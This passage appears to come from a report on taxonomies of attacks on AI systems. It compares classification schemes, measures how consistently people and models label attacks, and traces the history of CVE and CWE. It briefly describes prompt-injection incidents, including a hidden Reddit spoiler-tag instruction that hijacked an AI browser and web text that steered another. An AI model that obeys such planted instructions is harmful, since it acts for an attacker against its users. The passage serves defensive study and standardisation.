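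However, Cisco's scheme has not replaced any of the major ones. OWASP and MITRE updated their lists in 2026, and NIST began work on a new edition. Personal connections between the groups didn't prevent the duplication. Hyrum Anderson, who co-wrote the AIUC-1 announcement with Cisco's lead author, also co-wrote NIST's 2025 taxonomy with five others.

### HiddenLayer's narrower scheme

HiddenLayer tried to unify only the techniques for writing malicious prompts. The third version of its scheme, from June 2026, groups them into eight tactics by the mechanism they exploit. It records the attacker's objective separately, so a technique can be listed once whatever its purpose. The same arrangement would remove the duplicates in NIST's taxonomy.

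HiddenLayer's scheme also borrows from NIST. Its three headings for an attack's impact include the phrases "privacy compromise", "integrity violation" and "availability breakdown", three of NIST's four objectives for attacks on generative AI. Damianakis and Psounis consider the scheme one of the closest to their own, but object that it mixes how a text is built with how it reaches the model.

Both companies ended up adding a scheme. Neither company's work has led an organisation to withdraw its list or replace its categories with somebody else's, which is what it would take to remove one. HiddenLayer's scheme causes less trouble because it is narrower and reuses established terms. Anyone repeating the comparison of 44 schemes would now have to include PIAtlas as the forty-fifth, but its published mapping is machine-readable, which makes it easier to translate the older schemes into the new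 one.

### Are several axes a defect?

Classifying attacks along a single axis would leave out too much. Two of the incidents that Damianakis and Psounis examined involved AI browsers. Researchers at the browser company Brave took over Perplexity's Comet with an instruction behind a Reddit spoiler tag, while researchers at Cyberhaven steered ChatGPT Atlas with visible text on a web page. PIAtlas gives both attacks the same single class because both used only a direct instruction. But only the first was hidden from a casual reader, which matters to anyone deciding whether human review would catch them. Damianakis and Psounis themselves say that in many incidents the attack worked because of how it was delivered.

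Separate schemes would also be reasonable because different people need different information. Someone training a filter needs to know how attackers write their texts. An administrator deciding whether an assistant may load outside images needs to know how data gets out, and an investigator needs to find out how far an attack went.

Mixing axes within one level of a list does more harm. OWASP's Top 10 includes Prompt Injection, which is a method, alongside Sensitive Information Disclosure, which is a result. EchoLeak involved both, so two analysts who each assign one category per case could count it differently and both be right. Cisco says its top level describes why an attacker acts, but the 19 objectives there include "Jailbreak" and "Masquerading / Obfuscation / Impersonation", which describe how. The mixture matters less in a ranked list such as OWASP's, which is meant to draw attention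 to urgent problems rather than to sort every case. Cisco, however, offers its framework as a way to classify the full range of AI risks.

It is therefore sensible for schemes to divide the work by classifying along different axes, as long as each scheme states its axis and keeps to it. The results also need a shared identifier to connect them. EchoLeak has a CVE number, so people can combine what different schemes record about it. Attack techniques have no identifier that all the schemes use, so Damianakis and Psounis had to match 1,488 categories by reading them.

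Separate fields for route, wording, goal, stage and weakness would remove many of the apparent conflicts, but not the dispute between OWASP and NIST over jailbreaks. Both organisations use "prompt injection" for a method of attack, and they would still have to agree on which attacks the term covers.

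## Whether different people and models give an attack the same label

People share a taxonomy in practice only if they independently put the same attack in the same category. Otherwise, nobody can usefully compare their counts of attacks in each category, even if they all use the same list. Giving several people the same attacks and comparing their labels shows whether the definitions are clear enough.

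Few researchers have tested whether different people and models give an attack on AI the same label. In the tests that exist, they agree well on what the attacker wants and less well on the exact technique. Agreement on OWASP's categories was much lower in the one study that comes close to testing them.

### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items to which two labellers give the same label. It can be misleading when there are few categories, or when one category is very common, because the labellers will then often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

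κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two analysts sort 100 attacks and agree on 72. Given how often each analyst uses each category, they would have agreed on about seven by chance. Kappa is then (0.72 − 0.07) / (1 − 0.07), or about 0.70.

When annotators choose from a long list of options, chance agreement is near zero and kappa stays close to raw agreement. In *VICBench* (2026), two annotators searched project histories for the code change behind each of 100 vulnerabilities. They agreed on 71, chance agreement was about 1%, and kappa was 0.707. When nearly every item belongs in one category, chance agreement is high and kappa can be much lower than raw agreement. *Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2023) reports 95% average agreement but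 only a moderate kappa. By the usual convention, kappa values from 0.21 to 0.40 are fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and above 0.80 almost perfect.

When an attack can have several labels, researchers often use the F1 score to compare a labeller with a reference. Precision is the share of the labeller's labels that are in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference labels that the labeller found. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) and does not subtract chance agreement. If the reference lists two techniques and a model lists those two plus a third, its precision is 2/3, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.80.

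### Two experts and two models

Iyer and colleagues, who built the tree of 507 categories from research papers, had two experts independently label 115 attacks. They also had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 relabel 200 attacks that Gemini had sorted, using the same instructions. The table shows agreement at three levels of detail. The middle level combines the attacker's target with the type of defence the attack gets around, such as input filters or safety training. The experts' figure for targets comes from the paper's breakdown of the disagreements.

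| Level | Number of options | Two experts | Gemini and Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's target | 4 | 93.9% | 94.5% |
| Target and defence | 24 | 86.1% (κ = 0.84) | 80.5% |
| End category | 507 | 70.4% (κ = 0.70) | 63.0% |

Agreement fell as the categories became narrower, but many of the disagreements were about how specific the label should be. The experts chose different end categories for 34 attacks. In 29 of these cases, one expert accepted Gemini's label while the other wanted a more specific category on the same branch. For six of the 15 attacks on private information, the experts disagreed even at the middle level. One of these six was the "Repeat Attack", which could count as a way of disguising text or as a way of extracting data.

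The models' labels also differed most often over obfuscation. They differed six times over whether an attack relied on persuasion or obfuscation, and five times over whether it relied on plain instructions or obfuscation.

The experts were judging labels that Gemini had suggested, which may have pulled their answers together. They also had different standards, with one accepting 92% of Gemini's labels and the other 72%. Iyer and colleagues give a margin of error from 87.4% to 95.0% for Gemini's 92% accuracy on the sample of 200. That margin allows for luck in choosing the sample but not for the choice of judge, which could evidently matter more.

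The 94.5% agreement on targets is partly due to chance, because most attacks in the collection aim to bypass safety rules. If both models had chosen targets at random in the same proportions as the tree's categories, they would have agreed about 58% of the time. Correcting for this gives a kappa of roughly 0.87, which is still high. The models may also make the same mistakes, because they learned from much of the same text. Even so, the result supports the finding that research has shifted from safety bypasses toward tool hijacking, because the share of safety bypasses fell by 18 percentage points, while the models disagreed about the target of only 5.5% of attacks.

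### Agreement with a scheme's designer

Damianakis and Psounis had a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, label 8,663 attack texts with the techniques in PIAtlas, their scheme for classifying how attacks are worded, and quote the words that justified each label. Damianakis then labelled 300 of the texts without seeing Claude's answers or where the texts came from. Claude's F1 against his labels was 0.97 for the six classes and 0.92 for the 34 techniques. Kappa for the individual classes ranged from 0.90 to 0.97.

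Agreement is lower when all of an attack's labels must match. Claude and Damianakis chose the same set of classes for 87.3% of the texts, but the same techniques for only 56%. A single extra technique makes two sets different but barely lowers F1. The labels are therefore good enough for estimating how common a class is, but not for finding every attack that uses an exact combination of techniques.

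Agreement with Damianakis is a weak test, because a designer of the scheme can fill gaps in vague rules from memory, while an outsider has to guess. Claude had no such memory, so its high scores show that the written rules convey much of what the designers intended. But they don't show that two security analysts reading the same rules would agree with each other, and Damianakis and Psounis acknowledge that one human labeller cannot settle this. Claude also gave nearly the same labels when it labelled 64 texts twice, with an F1 of 0.99 for classes, but a labeller can repeat the same misreading.

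The authors used the comparison to correct their statistics. Claude found obfuscation in 110 of the 300 texts, and Damianakis found it in 100. Allowing for such differences lowered the estimated share of competition attacks that use obfuscation from 68.7% to 63.2%, but did not change the share that use structural spoofing.

### Grouping attacks without labels

Damianakis and Psounis also compared their labels with groups that software had formed without seeing the labels. They took 4,663 attack templates from benchmarks, with the attacker's actual request removed. An encoder model turned each template into a list of numbers, giving similar templates similar lists. They instructed the encoder to represent rhetorical strategy and ignore topic, then used a standard method to sort the templates into 33 clusters.

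Adjusted mutual information (AMI) measures how much an attack's cluster reveals about its labels, after subtracting what chance would produce. It is about 0 for random groups and 1 for identical ones. The clusters scored 0.51 when the encoder had a special instruction and 0.36 when it had none. Grouping the templates by source benchmark scored 0.40, because each benchmark tends to reuse the same techniques.

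The clusters therefore captured something about how attacks are built, beyond which benchmark they came from. This is further evidence that the PIAtlas labels reflect real patterns in the text, which agreement with the designer could not show on its own. One benchmark supplied 2,000 of the templates by combining five patterns with 400 tool names. Without it, the clusters had only a modest advantage, scoring 0.37 against 0.32 for grouping by benchmark.

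The clusters also failed to group similar attacks from different benchmarks. Two templates with the same technique labels but from different benchmarks shared a cluster only 0.2% of the time, compared with 4.8% for random pairs. Each benchmark's writing style still affected the clustering more than the technique did. Even a perfect match between clusters and labels would not show that people can apply the labels consistently.

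### OWASP's categories

The closest test of OWASP's labels is *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, by Lambros and Wilson (2026), two leaders of the project. They had three language models sort 6,639 incident records into 20 categories: the ten on the list, six candidates for it, and four narrower risks that OWASP had merged into existing entries. The models could also mark a record as out of scope.

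One author then reviewed 1,200 records, choosing a label from the text alone before looking at the models' votes and making a final decision. The first label differed from the models' consensus about 75% of the time, but the reviewer overruled the consensus in only 553 cases, or 46%. So in at least about 350 cases, the reviewer disagreed with the models at first and sided with them after seeing their votes. Seeing other answers can evidently change a label, which is a good reason to collect labels independently.

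The models' precision varied widely between categories. They were right 93% of the time when they chose Prompt Injection or Supply Chain, but 31% of the time when they chose Hidden Context Exposure. Precision was lower there partly because attackers often expose a system prompt to write a better injection, so one incident can fit both Hidden Context Exposure and Prompt Injection. Precision was only 13% for Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, because the models confused that category with data poisoning. A deepfake video that spreads political lies could fit three of the 20 categories, because it is misinformation, an abuse of AI as a weapon, and an attack that works through images.

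Lambros and Wilson blame ambiguous categories for the disagreement. That is plausible, but they had only one reviewer, so they can't rule out that the models were poor labellers or that the reviewer had unusual views. Some of the disagreement was probably about whether a record belonged on the list, since about 38% of the 1,200 did not. In a smaller check, the method reproduced only 26% of the label assignments for 46 incidents that OWASP's agent security group had collected. The kappa of 0.20 that Lambros and Wilson highlight measures agreement between experts' ranking of the risks and a ranking based on incidents, rather than agreement on labels.

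Both authors are involved with OWASP or ATLAS. It is hard to find results from any test in which outside practitioners independently labeled the same attacks under either scheme. Such a test would take few resources and be more informative than another table linking the two schemes.

### Human labelling in software security

Security specialists have tested their agreement on older schemes, with widely varying results. The best comparison for ATLAS is ATT&CK, because MITRE modelled ATLAS on it. For *CTI2TTP* (2026), pairs of annotators marked which ATT&CK techniques appeared in each sentence of reports about real intrusions. Their average kappa was 0.76 before they discussed their answers. They often disagreed when one sentence described two actions, such as stealing a password and then moving to another computer. Attacks on AI agents also consist of several steps, so annotators using ATLAS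 are likely to have the same problem.

Agreement on CWE, the list of software weaknesses, depends heavily on what people are asked to judge. In *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot* (2023), one of the authors and a doctoral student checked programs for a fixed list of CWE weaknesses and reached a kappa of 0.962. For *On Privacy Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Software Systems* (2021), two coders sorted existing CWE and CVE entries by privacy threat and reached about 0.87 on both lists. *Reading Between the Code Lines* (2026) reports a kappa of only 0.34 when two researchers with security experience judged whether 361 programmers' comments pointed to a security flaw, before they tried to choose a CWE number.

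None of these studies measured how consistently vulnerability database staff choose among more than 900 CWE entries for a new flaw. Two databases filed EchoLeak under different CWE numbers, so staff can disagree, but one case can't show how often they do.

The largest of these human studies concerns severity. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives a flaw a score from 0 to 10 based on eight questions, such as whether the attack needs a user to do something. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, gave 196 CVSS users descriptions of common flaws to score. One was a stored cross-site scripting flaw, where an attacker plants code in a web page that runs in the browser of anyone who opens the page. The official examples count opening the page as user interaction, but only 58% of participants did. Their agreement was 0.02 on a scale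 where 0 means random answers and 1 means full agreement.

Another question is whether a flaw affects anything beyond the security scope of the vulnerable component. About 60% of participants answered no and 40% yes for every flaw examined on this point, even though the flaws were different. One participant compared asking ten people for their opinion to tossing ten coins.

When 59 participants scored two of the same flaws again nine months later, 68% gave at least one a different severity rating than they had the first time, such as "high" instead of "medium". This matters more than a dispute over names because an error in a severity score can lead a team to fix the wrong flaw first.

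Wunder and colleagues found no link between years of using CVSS and scoring accuracy. People who consulted the official documents while scoring did better, but about 30% of participants had never read them, and guidance on difficult cases was spread over three documents. This suggests that schemes for labelling AI attacks would gain more from short rules for borderline cases, placed where people choose the label, than from experienced labellers. PIAtlas has such rules, though only its designer and a model have tested them.

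People may keep using a shared scheme even when they agree poorly on how to apply it. About 85% of the participants considered CVSS inconsistent, but 80% still found it useful, partly because customers and suppliers already knew it.

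## How software security arrived at shared lists of flaws

Besides CVSS, software security has two shared lists, CVE and CWE. CVE, the older one, appeared more than twenty years after researchers began classifying flaws. Early researchers looked for the right set of classes, but none of their taxonomies became a standard. The field agreed on a shared list in 1999, after two MITRE employees proposed numbering the flaws first and classifying them later.

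### The early taxonomies

In the 1970s, ARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, paid for two large studies of operating systems, which run a computer's other programs and control who can read which data. The first was RISOS (Research in Secured Operating Systems), at Lawrence Livermore Laboratory in California. *Security Analysis and Enhancements of Computer Operating Systems* (Abbott, Chin and colleagues, 1976) examined three systems, two of which were common in federal computer centres. The same flaws kept appearing in different systems, and the editors hoped the report would reduce this repetition.

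Abbott and colleagues wrote their taxonomy as a sentence with five blanks: who the user is, what sort of flaw they use, which resource they gain access to, by what method, and what they do with it. In their example, an ordinary user exploits an operating system flaw to gain access to information by searching through what other people have left behind, then reads the data. Each blank has its own options, so a change in the attacker's purpose doesn't change the class of the flaw. NIST's AI taxonomy doesn't separate the parts of an attack this way, so some methods have several identifiers there.

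They then divided operating system flaws into seven classes, according to the programmers' mistake:

- incomplete parameter validation, where the system doesn't fully check a request
- inconsistent parameter validation, where different parts of the system check by different rules
- implicit sharing of privileged or confidential data
- asynchronous validation or inadequate serialization, where something can change between the check and the use
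- inadequate identification, authentication or authorization
- a prohibition or limit that users can violate
- an exploitable logic error

The second study, at the University of Southern California, was Protection Analysis. Its main goal, according to the final report, *Protection Analysis* (Bisbey and Hollingworth, 1978), was to make security evaluation cheaper and less dependent on the evaluator's skill. The researchers collected more than 100 errors from six operating systems to find patterns that software could search for. They started with ten categories and later regrouped them into four. *Protection Operating Systems* (Carlstedt, 1978), also written at the university, indexes the subject's terminology.

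Landwehr, Bull and colleagues (1994) report in *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples* that the project's method was difficult to automate. They also report that the project's researchers never published their database of errors, which no longer exists, so nobody can sort those errors again to test the categories.

Landwehr and colleagues at the US Naval Research Laboratory published descriptions of all 50 flaws in their collection. They classified each flaw by how it got into the system, when it got in, and where it was. One example involved a compiler, a program that translates a programmer's source code into the object code a computer runs. This compiler had been rigged to secretly add malicious instructions. They classified the flaw as a Trojan horse that copies itself (how), introduced through object code during development (when), and located in support software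 (where).

Different answers to the three questions call for different remedies. More testing and code review should help if most flaws are accidents, but an organisation may do better to choose its programmers more carefully if saboteurs plant them. Of the 50 flaws, 32 were accidents, but Landwehr and colleagues warned against drawing strong conclusions from such counts because they had chosen old, public cases rather than a random sample.

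| Study | Flaws examined | Axis |
|---|---|---|
| RISOS, 1976 | 17 in three operating systems | The programmers' mistake |
| Protection Analysis, 1978 | More than 100 in six operating systems | The recurring pattern of error |
| Landwehr and colleagues, 1994 | 50, mostly in operating systems | How, when and where the flaw arose, recorded separately |

All three studies used the terms "validation" and "serialization", and Landwehr and colleagues took most of their names for accidental flaws from the two earlier schemes. But the studies drew their categories differently. Protection Analysis counted some failures to handle boundary conditions, such as a full queue, as validation errors, while Landwehr and colleagues gave boundary conditions a separate class. AI taxonomies now likewise use familiar names within different groupings.

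### One flaw in several classes

Bishop and Bailey (1996), in *A Critical Analysis of Vulnerability Taxonomies*, wanted a scheme that placed each vulnerability in exactly one class, as biologists place each animal in one species. People could then count the flaws of each type and decide where to concentrate their efforts. Bishop and Bailey reviewed RISOS, Protection Analysis and a newer scheme by Taimur Aslam, and showed that two sample flaws each fitted several classes under all three. The class an analyst chose depended on the analyst's viewpoint and on how much detail they considered.

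An attack that Abbott and colleagues describe illustrates the difficulty. On the computers they studied, a control program had full power over the machine, and users' programs had to ask it for services. The attack has four steps:

1. The user's program puts an instruction into a register, a small store inside the processor. If the computer ever ran this instruction, it would jump to a place the user had chosen.
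2. The program makes an ordinary request. The control program saves the contents of the registers in its own memory, including the planted instruction.
3. The program makes a second request, which has to include the address of a routine in the control program. The user supplies the address of the planted instruction instead.
4. The control program approves the request and goes to that address. The instruction sends it back to the user's program with full power still switched on.

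Abbott and colleagues classify this flaw as incomplete parameter validation, because the control program accepted an address it should have refused. Someone who starts from the rule that ordinary users must never have full power could equally call it a prohibition that users can violate. The classification also depends on how broadly one looks at the flaw. It can be described as one missing check, or as a design that let the machine run saved data as instructions, much as an LLM application lets a model follow instructions in an email. The broader view may lead a programmer to redesign the memory instead of only adding the check.

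Three years later, Bishop (1999) tried to get around the problem in *Vulnerabilities Analysis* by breaking vulnerabilities into smaller parts, called "primitive conditions". Bishop argued that preventing these conditions would prevent vulnerabilities, including ones nobody had discovered yet. In the attack on the control program, one condition would be that users' data ends up in privileged memory, and another would be that the control program accepts an address there. Willison's advice to remove any one of the three abilities in the lethal trifecta follows the same logic. But Bishop's idea was still a research model, and people who ran security tools had a more basic problem.

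### Numbers before classes

MITRE had bought tools from several companies to protect its own network, including scanners that looked for vulnerabilities and intrusion detection systems that raised an alarm when an attack seemed to be under way. MITRE wanted to know whether an alarm concerned a vulnerability that a scanner had already found. But each tool had its own database and its own names for vulnerabilities, as *Towards a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities* (Mann and Christey, 1999) explained.

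Their example was a 1991 flaw in NFS, a system for sharing files over a network. An attacker could get at files by guessing the "handles" that identified them. One company's database listed the flaw as "nfs-guess", and another's scanner listed it as "NFS file handle guessing check". The public advisory covered it along with other flaws, under a title that named the patches. Only an expert who read all three descriptions could tell that they referred to the same flaw.

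Counting vulnerabilities was no easier. One scanner had 13 tests related to NFS, and each listed the same six advisories as background. A search for NFS returned 20 entries in one database and four in another. Mann and Christey could not determine from these sources how many NFS vulnerabilities there were.

Mann and Christey thought that a good taxonomy was worth having but that the field should not wait for one. Antoine Lavoisier and his colleagues listed 33 chemical elements in 1787, and chemists used such lists for 82 years before Dmitri Mendeleev arranged the elements in his periodic table. Zoologists once counted the grizzly and the Kodiak bear as separate species and later merged them. Mann and Christey concluded that a first list could contain mistakes, as long as the community agreed on how to correct it.

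The comparison with chemistry is a little generous, because people partly decide where one vulnerability ends and the next begins. Mann and Christey knew this, but argued that existing tools already described vulnerabilities at roughly the same level of detail. The tools' entries were narrower than "buffer overflow" but broader than each individual fault in each version of a program. This shared level of detail made a common list much easier to start. Names for AI attacks have no such agreed level, which is why Iyer and colleagues' papers gave such different totals.

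Mann and Christey proposed to record only a unique name and a description for each vulnerability. They hadn't been able to settle even how to record the affected operating system, because listing every version and patch was impractical and a choice of four broad families left out too much. Each additional field would give people something else to disagree about. With a minimal list, a scanner company and an alarm company could each keep any other information they needed and link it to the same entry.

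A common list also reduces the work of translating between databases. Linking every pair of *n* databases directly takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 mappings, while linking each one to a central list takes only *n*. Ten databases would need 45 mappings without a central list and ten with one. The 44 AI schemes that Damianakis and Psounis compared would need 946 and 44.

Mapping entries through a common list loses some precision, so Mann and Christey defined three relations. Two entries could be equal, one could subsume the other, or they could intersect, sharing some characteristics but not all. Equality and subsumption can be used to infer further relations. If an advisory subsumes entry 1 on the common list, and a company's item 77 equals entry 1, then the advisory also subsumes item 77. Intersection doesn't allow this inference, because two entries that each overlap a third may have nothing in common.

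Mann and Christey also expected commercial rivalry to cause trouble. Some companies kept their lists secret, and one of the most complete databases was under copyright. They therefore suggested that a group of companies, academics and others build the list, with a neutral authority to resolve disputes if necessary.

### How CVE spread

MITRE released the list in September 1999. Route Fifty's *Mitre publishes a dictionary of security threats* (2000) reported that security companies immediately announced products compatible with it.

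Some of them were more cautious on a mailing list for firewall specialists. Marcus Ranum, whose company sold an intrusion detection system, called CVE a good start (quoted in Doty, 1999, *The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures taxonomy*). But he doubted that his team would rewrite its alerts unless customers demanded it, since it would have to add over 500 items to CVE. Ted Doty, of the security company ISS, didn't expect CVE to replace his company's database soon. He complained that users couldn't search CVE for, say, all the high-risk flaws in file-transfer software (quoted in Aylward, 1999).

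Doty was right that CVE lacked such groupings, but MITRE had left them out on purpose. Anton Aylward compared the list to a reference book that shows where the same words occur in different translations of the Bible. Shostack (1999), another participant, was delighted with the word for such a book and replied, "CVE is a concordance." CVE was still described as a taxonomy in the discussion's subject line.

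At first, MITRE's staff wrote every record, and an editorial board that included makers of security tools, academics and other specialists voted on each candidate. Each record contained only a number, a short description and a reference. The CVE Program's *25th Anniversary Report* (2024) gives a total of 321 records for 1999.

This arrangement struggled as businesses used more software. Backlogs grew, and some open-source developers still resent the long waits. The number format also limited the program to 9,999 vulnerabilities a year. In October 2016 the program began requiring its partner organisations, known as CVE Numbering Authorities, to publish their own records. Output more than doubled, from 6,457 records in 2016 to 14,644 in 2017. The number of authorities rose from 24 in 2016 to 408 by September 2024, when they were producing 84% of the records.

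Today, a researcher who finds a flaw can report it to the product's supplier. If the supplier is a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), it reserves a CVE number, which takes seconds, and publishes the record itself. If no other authority covers the product, a "CNA of last resort" can assign the number. Since 2024 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, has also been able to add details such as a severity score or a CWE number. These go in a separate part of the record, so they can't overwrite the supplier's text.

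Shared CVE numbers let a buyer compare two scanners by listing the flaws each can detect. A security team can use the number to match an alarm to a scan result and to the supplier's patch without reading three descriptions. People can do all of this even if they disagree about what kind of flaw a number refers to.

### The return to classification

CVE numbers help little in checking a program before its release, because nobody has yet published its flaws. By the mid-2000s, companies were selling tools that searched source code for likely mistakes. *The Case for Common Flaw Enumeration*, by Martin, Christey and Jarzombek, reports that software buyers, including government departments, wanted to require such checks in their contracts. They needed names for types of flaw so that they could compare the tools or specify in a contract which flaws a supplier must look for.

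In 2005, Katrina Tsipenyuk, Brian Chess and Gary McGraw published "Seven Pernicious Kingdoms". They sorted coding mistakes into broad kingdoms, such as "input validation and representation", and divided each kingdom into narrower phyla, borrowing both terms from biology. They kept the number of kingdoms small so that programmers could remember them, and added an eighth for problems outside the source code.

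MITRE started instead with individual cases. Since 1999 it had grouped vulnerabilities for its work on CVE, but the groups were too coarse to describe what code-checking tools could find. According to its *History*, MITRE revised them in 2005 for a NIST project sponsored by the US Department of Homeland Security. The result was PLOVER, the Preliminary List Of Vulnerability Examples for Researchers, which sorted more than 1,500 real vulnerabilities, each with its CVE number, into 290 types of weakness.

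MITRE based PLOVER on CVE, a public list of flaws, so other people could check whether PLOVER's types fitted the cases. Protection Analysis had also worked from real errors, but its collection disappeared.

The first version of CWE followed in 2006. MITRE combined PLOVER with ideas from the "kingdoms" taxonomy, the book *19 Deadly Sins* and several other sources. Each type of weakness received its own number and could appear in several arrangements, so MITRE didn't have to choose one author's scheme over the others.

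### Levels, views and a separate list of attacks

Bishop and Bailey had shown that the class of a flaw depends on the level of detail and the analyst's viewpoint. CWE's editors addressed the problem of detail by including several levels. MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, which is one arrangement of the CWE catalogue, defines four levels. The table shows one line of weaknesses from the broadest level to the narrowest.

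| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pillar | The most abstract kind of weakness | CWE-707, improper neutralization |
| Class | Very abstract, usually independent of any language or technology | CWE-74, injection |
| Base | Specific enough to suggest ways of finding and preventing it | CWE-94, code injection |
| Variant | Tied to a certain type of product, language or technology | CWE-95, eval injection |

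CWE-94 covers products that let outside input change code they are building. CWE-95 covers only those that then pass the input to a function, often called "eval", that runs text as code. Someone comparing programming languages may need the narrower entry, while a manager planning a training course may prefer the broader one. Two other kinds of entry describe combinations of weaknesses. A chain is a series that leads, one weakness after another, to a vulnerability, and a composite is a set that must all be present at once for a vulnerability to exist. The attack on the control program could be a chain.

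CWE's editors handled the second difficulty, viewpoint, by publishing many views. A view selects and arranges entries for a purpose or audience, such as hardware designers or Python programmers. CWE had 55 views by April 2026. An entry can appear in many views, and even twice in the same one. For example, the view for AI products lists three of its 17 weaknesses under both of its headings. MITRE forbids labeling a vulnerability with a view's number, because a view is not a type of flaw.

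MITRE's early groupings for CVE had covered attacks and faults together, but attacks got their own list in 2007, when the Department of Homeland Security launched CAPEC, the Common Attack Pattern Enumeration and Classification, which MITRE maintains. An attack pattern is a general attack technique. The same pattern can exploit different weaknesses, so a combined list would need an entry for every pairing of pattern and weakness. Trying thousands of passwords, for example, may succeed because the product allows unlimited attempts or because it accepts weak passwords.

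Separate lists also suit different readers, since a tester planning an attack starts from the pattern and a programmer starts from the weakness. CAPEC entries link to CWE numbers, so both readers can find the matching entry in the other list. The separation is hard to maintain when the underlying mistake is poorly understood, and MITRE admits that the mistakes behind many attacks on AI still are.

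### Cross-site scripting, a bad name that lasted

Cross-site scripting is the web flaw whose severity the CVSS users in Wunder and colleagues' study found hard to score. Security engineers at Microsoft chose the name in January 2000 for an attack that began on one website and ran a script in a page belonging to another. People soon used the name for related attacks that it described badly. An attacker may post malicious code as a comment on the same site where victims will read it, so the attack need not cross between sites. The attacker may not need a script either, since ordinary page formatting is enough to insert a fake login form.

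CWE-79 describes the weakness more accurately, as "Improper Neutralization of Input During Web Page Generation". Hardly anybody would say that in conversation, so the official title includes "Cross-site Scripting" in brackets. The entry also records 11 other terms. Eight of them name the three main varieties: "stored", "persistent" or "Type 2"; "reflected", "non-persistent" or "Type 1"; and "DOM-based" or "Type 0". The other three are "XSS", "HTML injection" and "CSS", a confusing abbreviation because web designers use it for the style sheets that control how a page looks.

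People don't have to agree on the best term for a flaw if it has a shared number. If one tool reports "persistent XSS" and another reports "stored XSS", both can add CWE-79, and a security team can combine the results. A newcomer can look up any of the terms and find the same definition. For the same reason, the catalogue's editors accept even mistaken terms, such as "path transversal", which they list as an alternative for path traversal.

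A count of CWE-79 flaws hides some detail because it combines all three varieties. A shared number also helps more when people use several names for the same thing than when they use one name for different things. Two companies that disagree about whether jailbreaks count as prompt injection could attach the same number to different sets of attacks, unless both accepted its definition.

### What made agreement possible

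ARPA paid for two substantial studies of software flaws in the 1970s, but funding alone didn't produce a shared scheme. Readers could learn from the studies' classes of flaws without having to adopt them. By 1999, the lack of common names for flaws was costing companies money. In *25 Years of CVE*, Shostack recalls that his start-up spent a great deal of effort working out what its competitors' products could detect. He drove to MITRE's office to lobby for common names.

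Companies could also adopt CVE with few changes. They could keep their databases, product names and ways of sorting flaws, and add one number to each entry. Replacing a company's own taxonomy would have been much harder, as Doty's response showed. Once enough products used the numbers, customers had a reason to expect them in other products.

Government support was important from the beginning, and more so for CWE. Several US agencies funded CVE in its early years, and the Department of Homeland Security took over after it was created in 2003. Joe Jarzombek, a department official, co-wrote the case for a common list of flaw types with two MITRE employees. Governments later wrote CVE into rules such as the European Union's NIS 2 directive on cybersecurity. Public money and commercial need were both present in 1999, so we can't tell from this history whether either would have been enough alone.

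The choice of MITRE also mattered because it sold no scanner, so companies could use its numbers without advertising a rival. CrowdStrike's and Cisco's AI taxonomies lack that advantage, however good their definitions are. MITRE also kept working on the problem for decades. Steve Christey, who co-wrote the 1999 proposal, was still CWE's technical lead in 2026.

### CWE after twenty years

The number of categories kept growing after agreement on a shared list. CWE 5.0 appeared on 28 October 2026, in the catalogue's twentieth year. According to MITRE's *CWE Version 5.0 and Schema 8.0 Now Available!* (2026), it contains 956 weaknesses, more than three times as many as PLOVER had types. Part of the growth came from mobile applications, which MITRE added in 2014, and hardware, which it added in 2020. The new version also allows entries to refer to development stages specific to AI and hardware.

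MITRE also changed some of CWE's basic vocabulary. It renamed "Category" to "Grouping" because people had long confused categories with classes, two words that mean nearly the same thing in everyday English. In CWE, a class is a broad type of weakness, whereas a category was only a heading for entries with something in common. Software that reads the catalogue may need rewriting to handle the changes, so MITRE released a parallel version, 4.21, in the old format.

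CWE already had a relation for narrower and broader weaknesses, but a hierarchy can't easily show two entries that share some cases when neither contains the other. The new "Overlaps" relation links these uncommon pairs, and it applies in both directions. It closely resembles the "intersects" relation that Mann and Christey proposed for matching databases 27 years earlier.

Another addition, "Dimensions", records which aspects of a weakness an entry concerns, such as the program's behaviour or the resource involved. Editors can also use it to show how two related entries differ. For example, a narrower entry might describe the same behaviour as its parent but a more specific resource. This brings CWE closer to the RISOS sentence with its separate blanks, and should help people see whether two labels conflict or describe different aspects of a flaw.

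Choosing the right entry remains difficult. MITRE's *2025 methodology* (2025) reports that, for its 2025 ranking of the most dangerous weaknesses, MITRE set aside 9,468 CVE records, 24% of those it was using, because their CWE labels might need changing. The records came from 281 numbering authorities, so the problem was evidently not confined to a few careless suppliers. MITRE selected many of the records with an imperfect keyword search and then reviewed them, so the 24% is not an error rate.

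MITRE's staff say that people often choose overly broad entries, and they advise labellers to describe the underlying weakness, not just its impact. Bishop and Bailey's two difficulties, level of detail and viewpoint, therefore still affect how people use the catalogue, even though its editors allow for both.

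## Naming of malware, hacker groups and branded bugs

CVE succeeded because companies could add its shared vulnerability numbers to their records without changing anything else. Shared numbers never took hold for malware (malicious programs such as viruses and worms) or for the hacker groups behind attacks, and companies still use their own names for both. Researchers still give some vulnerabilities catchy names in addition to their numbers.

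### Malware names and the numbers that failed

In 1991, three members of CARO, the Computer Antivirus Research Organization, agreed on a common format for virus names, with up to four parts: family, group, major variant and minor variant. Bontchev, one of the three, later wrote that it was still the most widely used scheme in antivirus products, though no product followed it completely. Microsoft's *Navne på malware*, the Danish edition of its naming guide, shows that the company still uses a CARO format. Companies that share a format can still assign the same file to different families.

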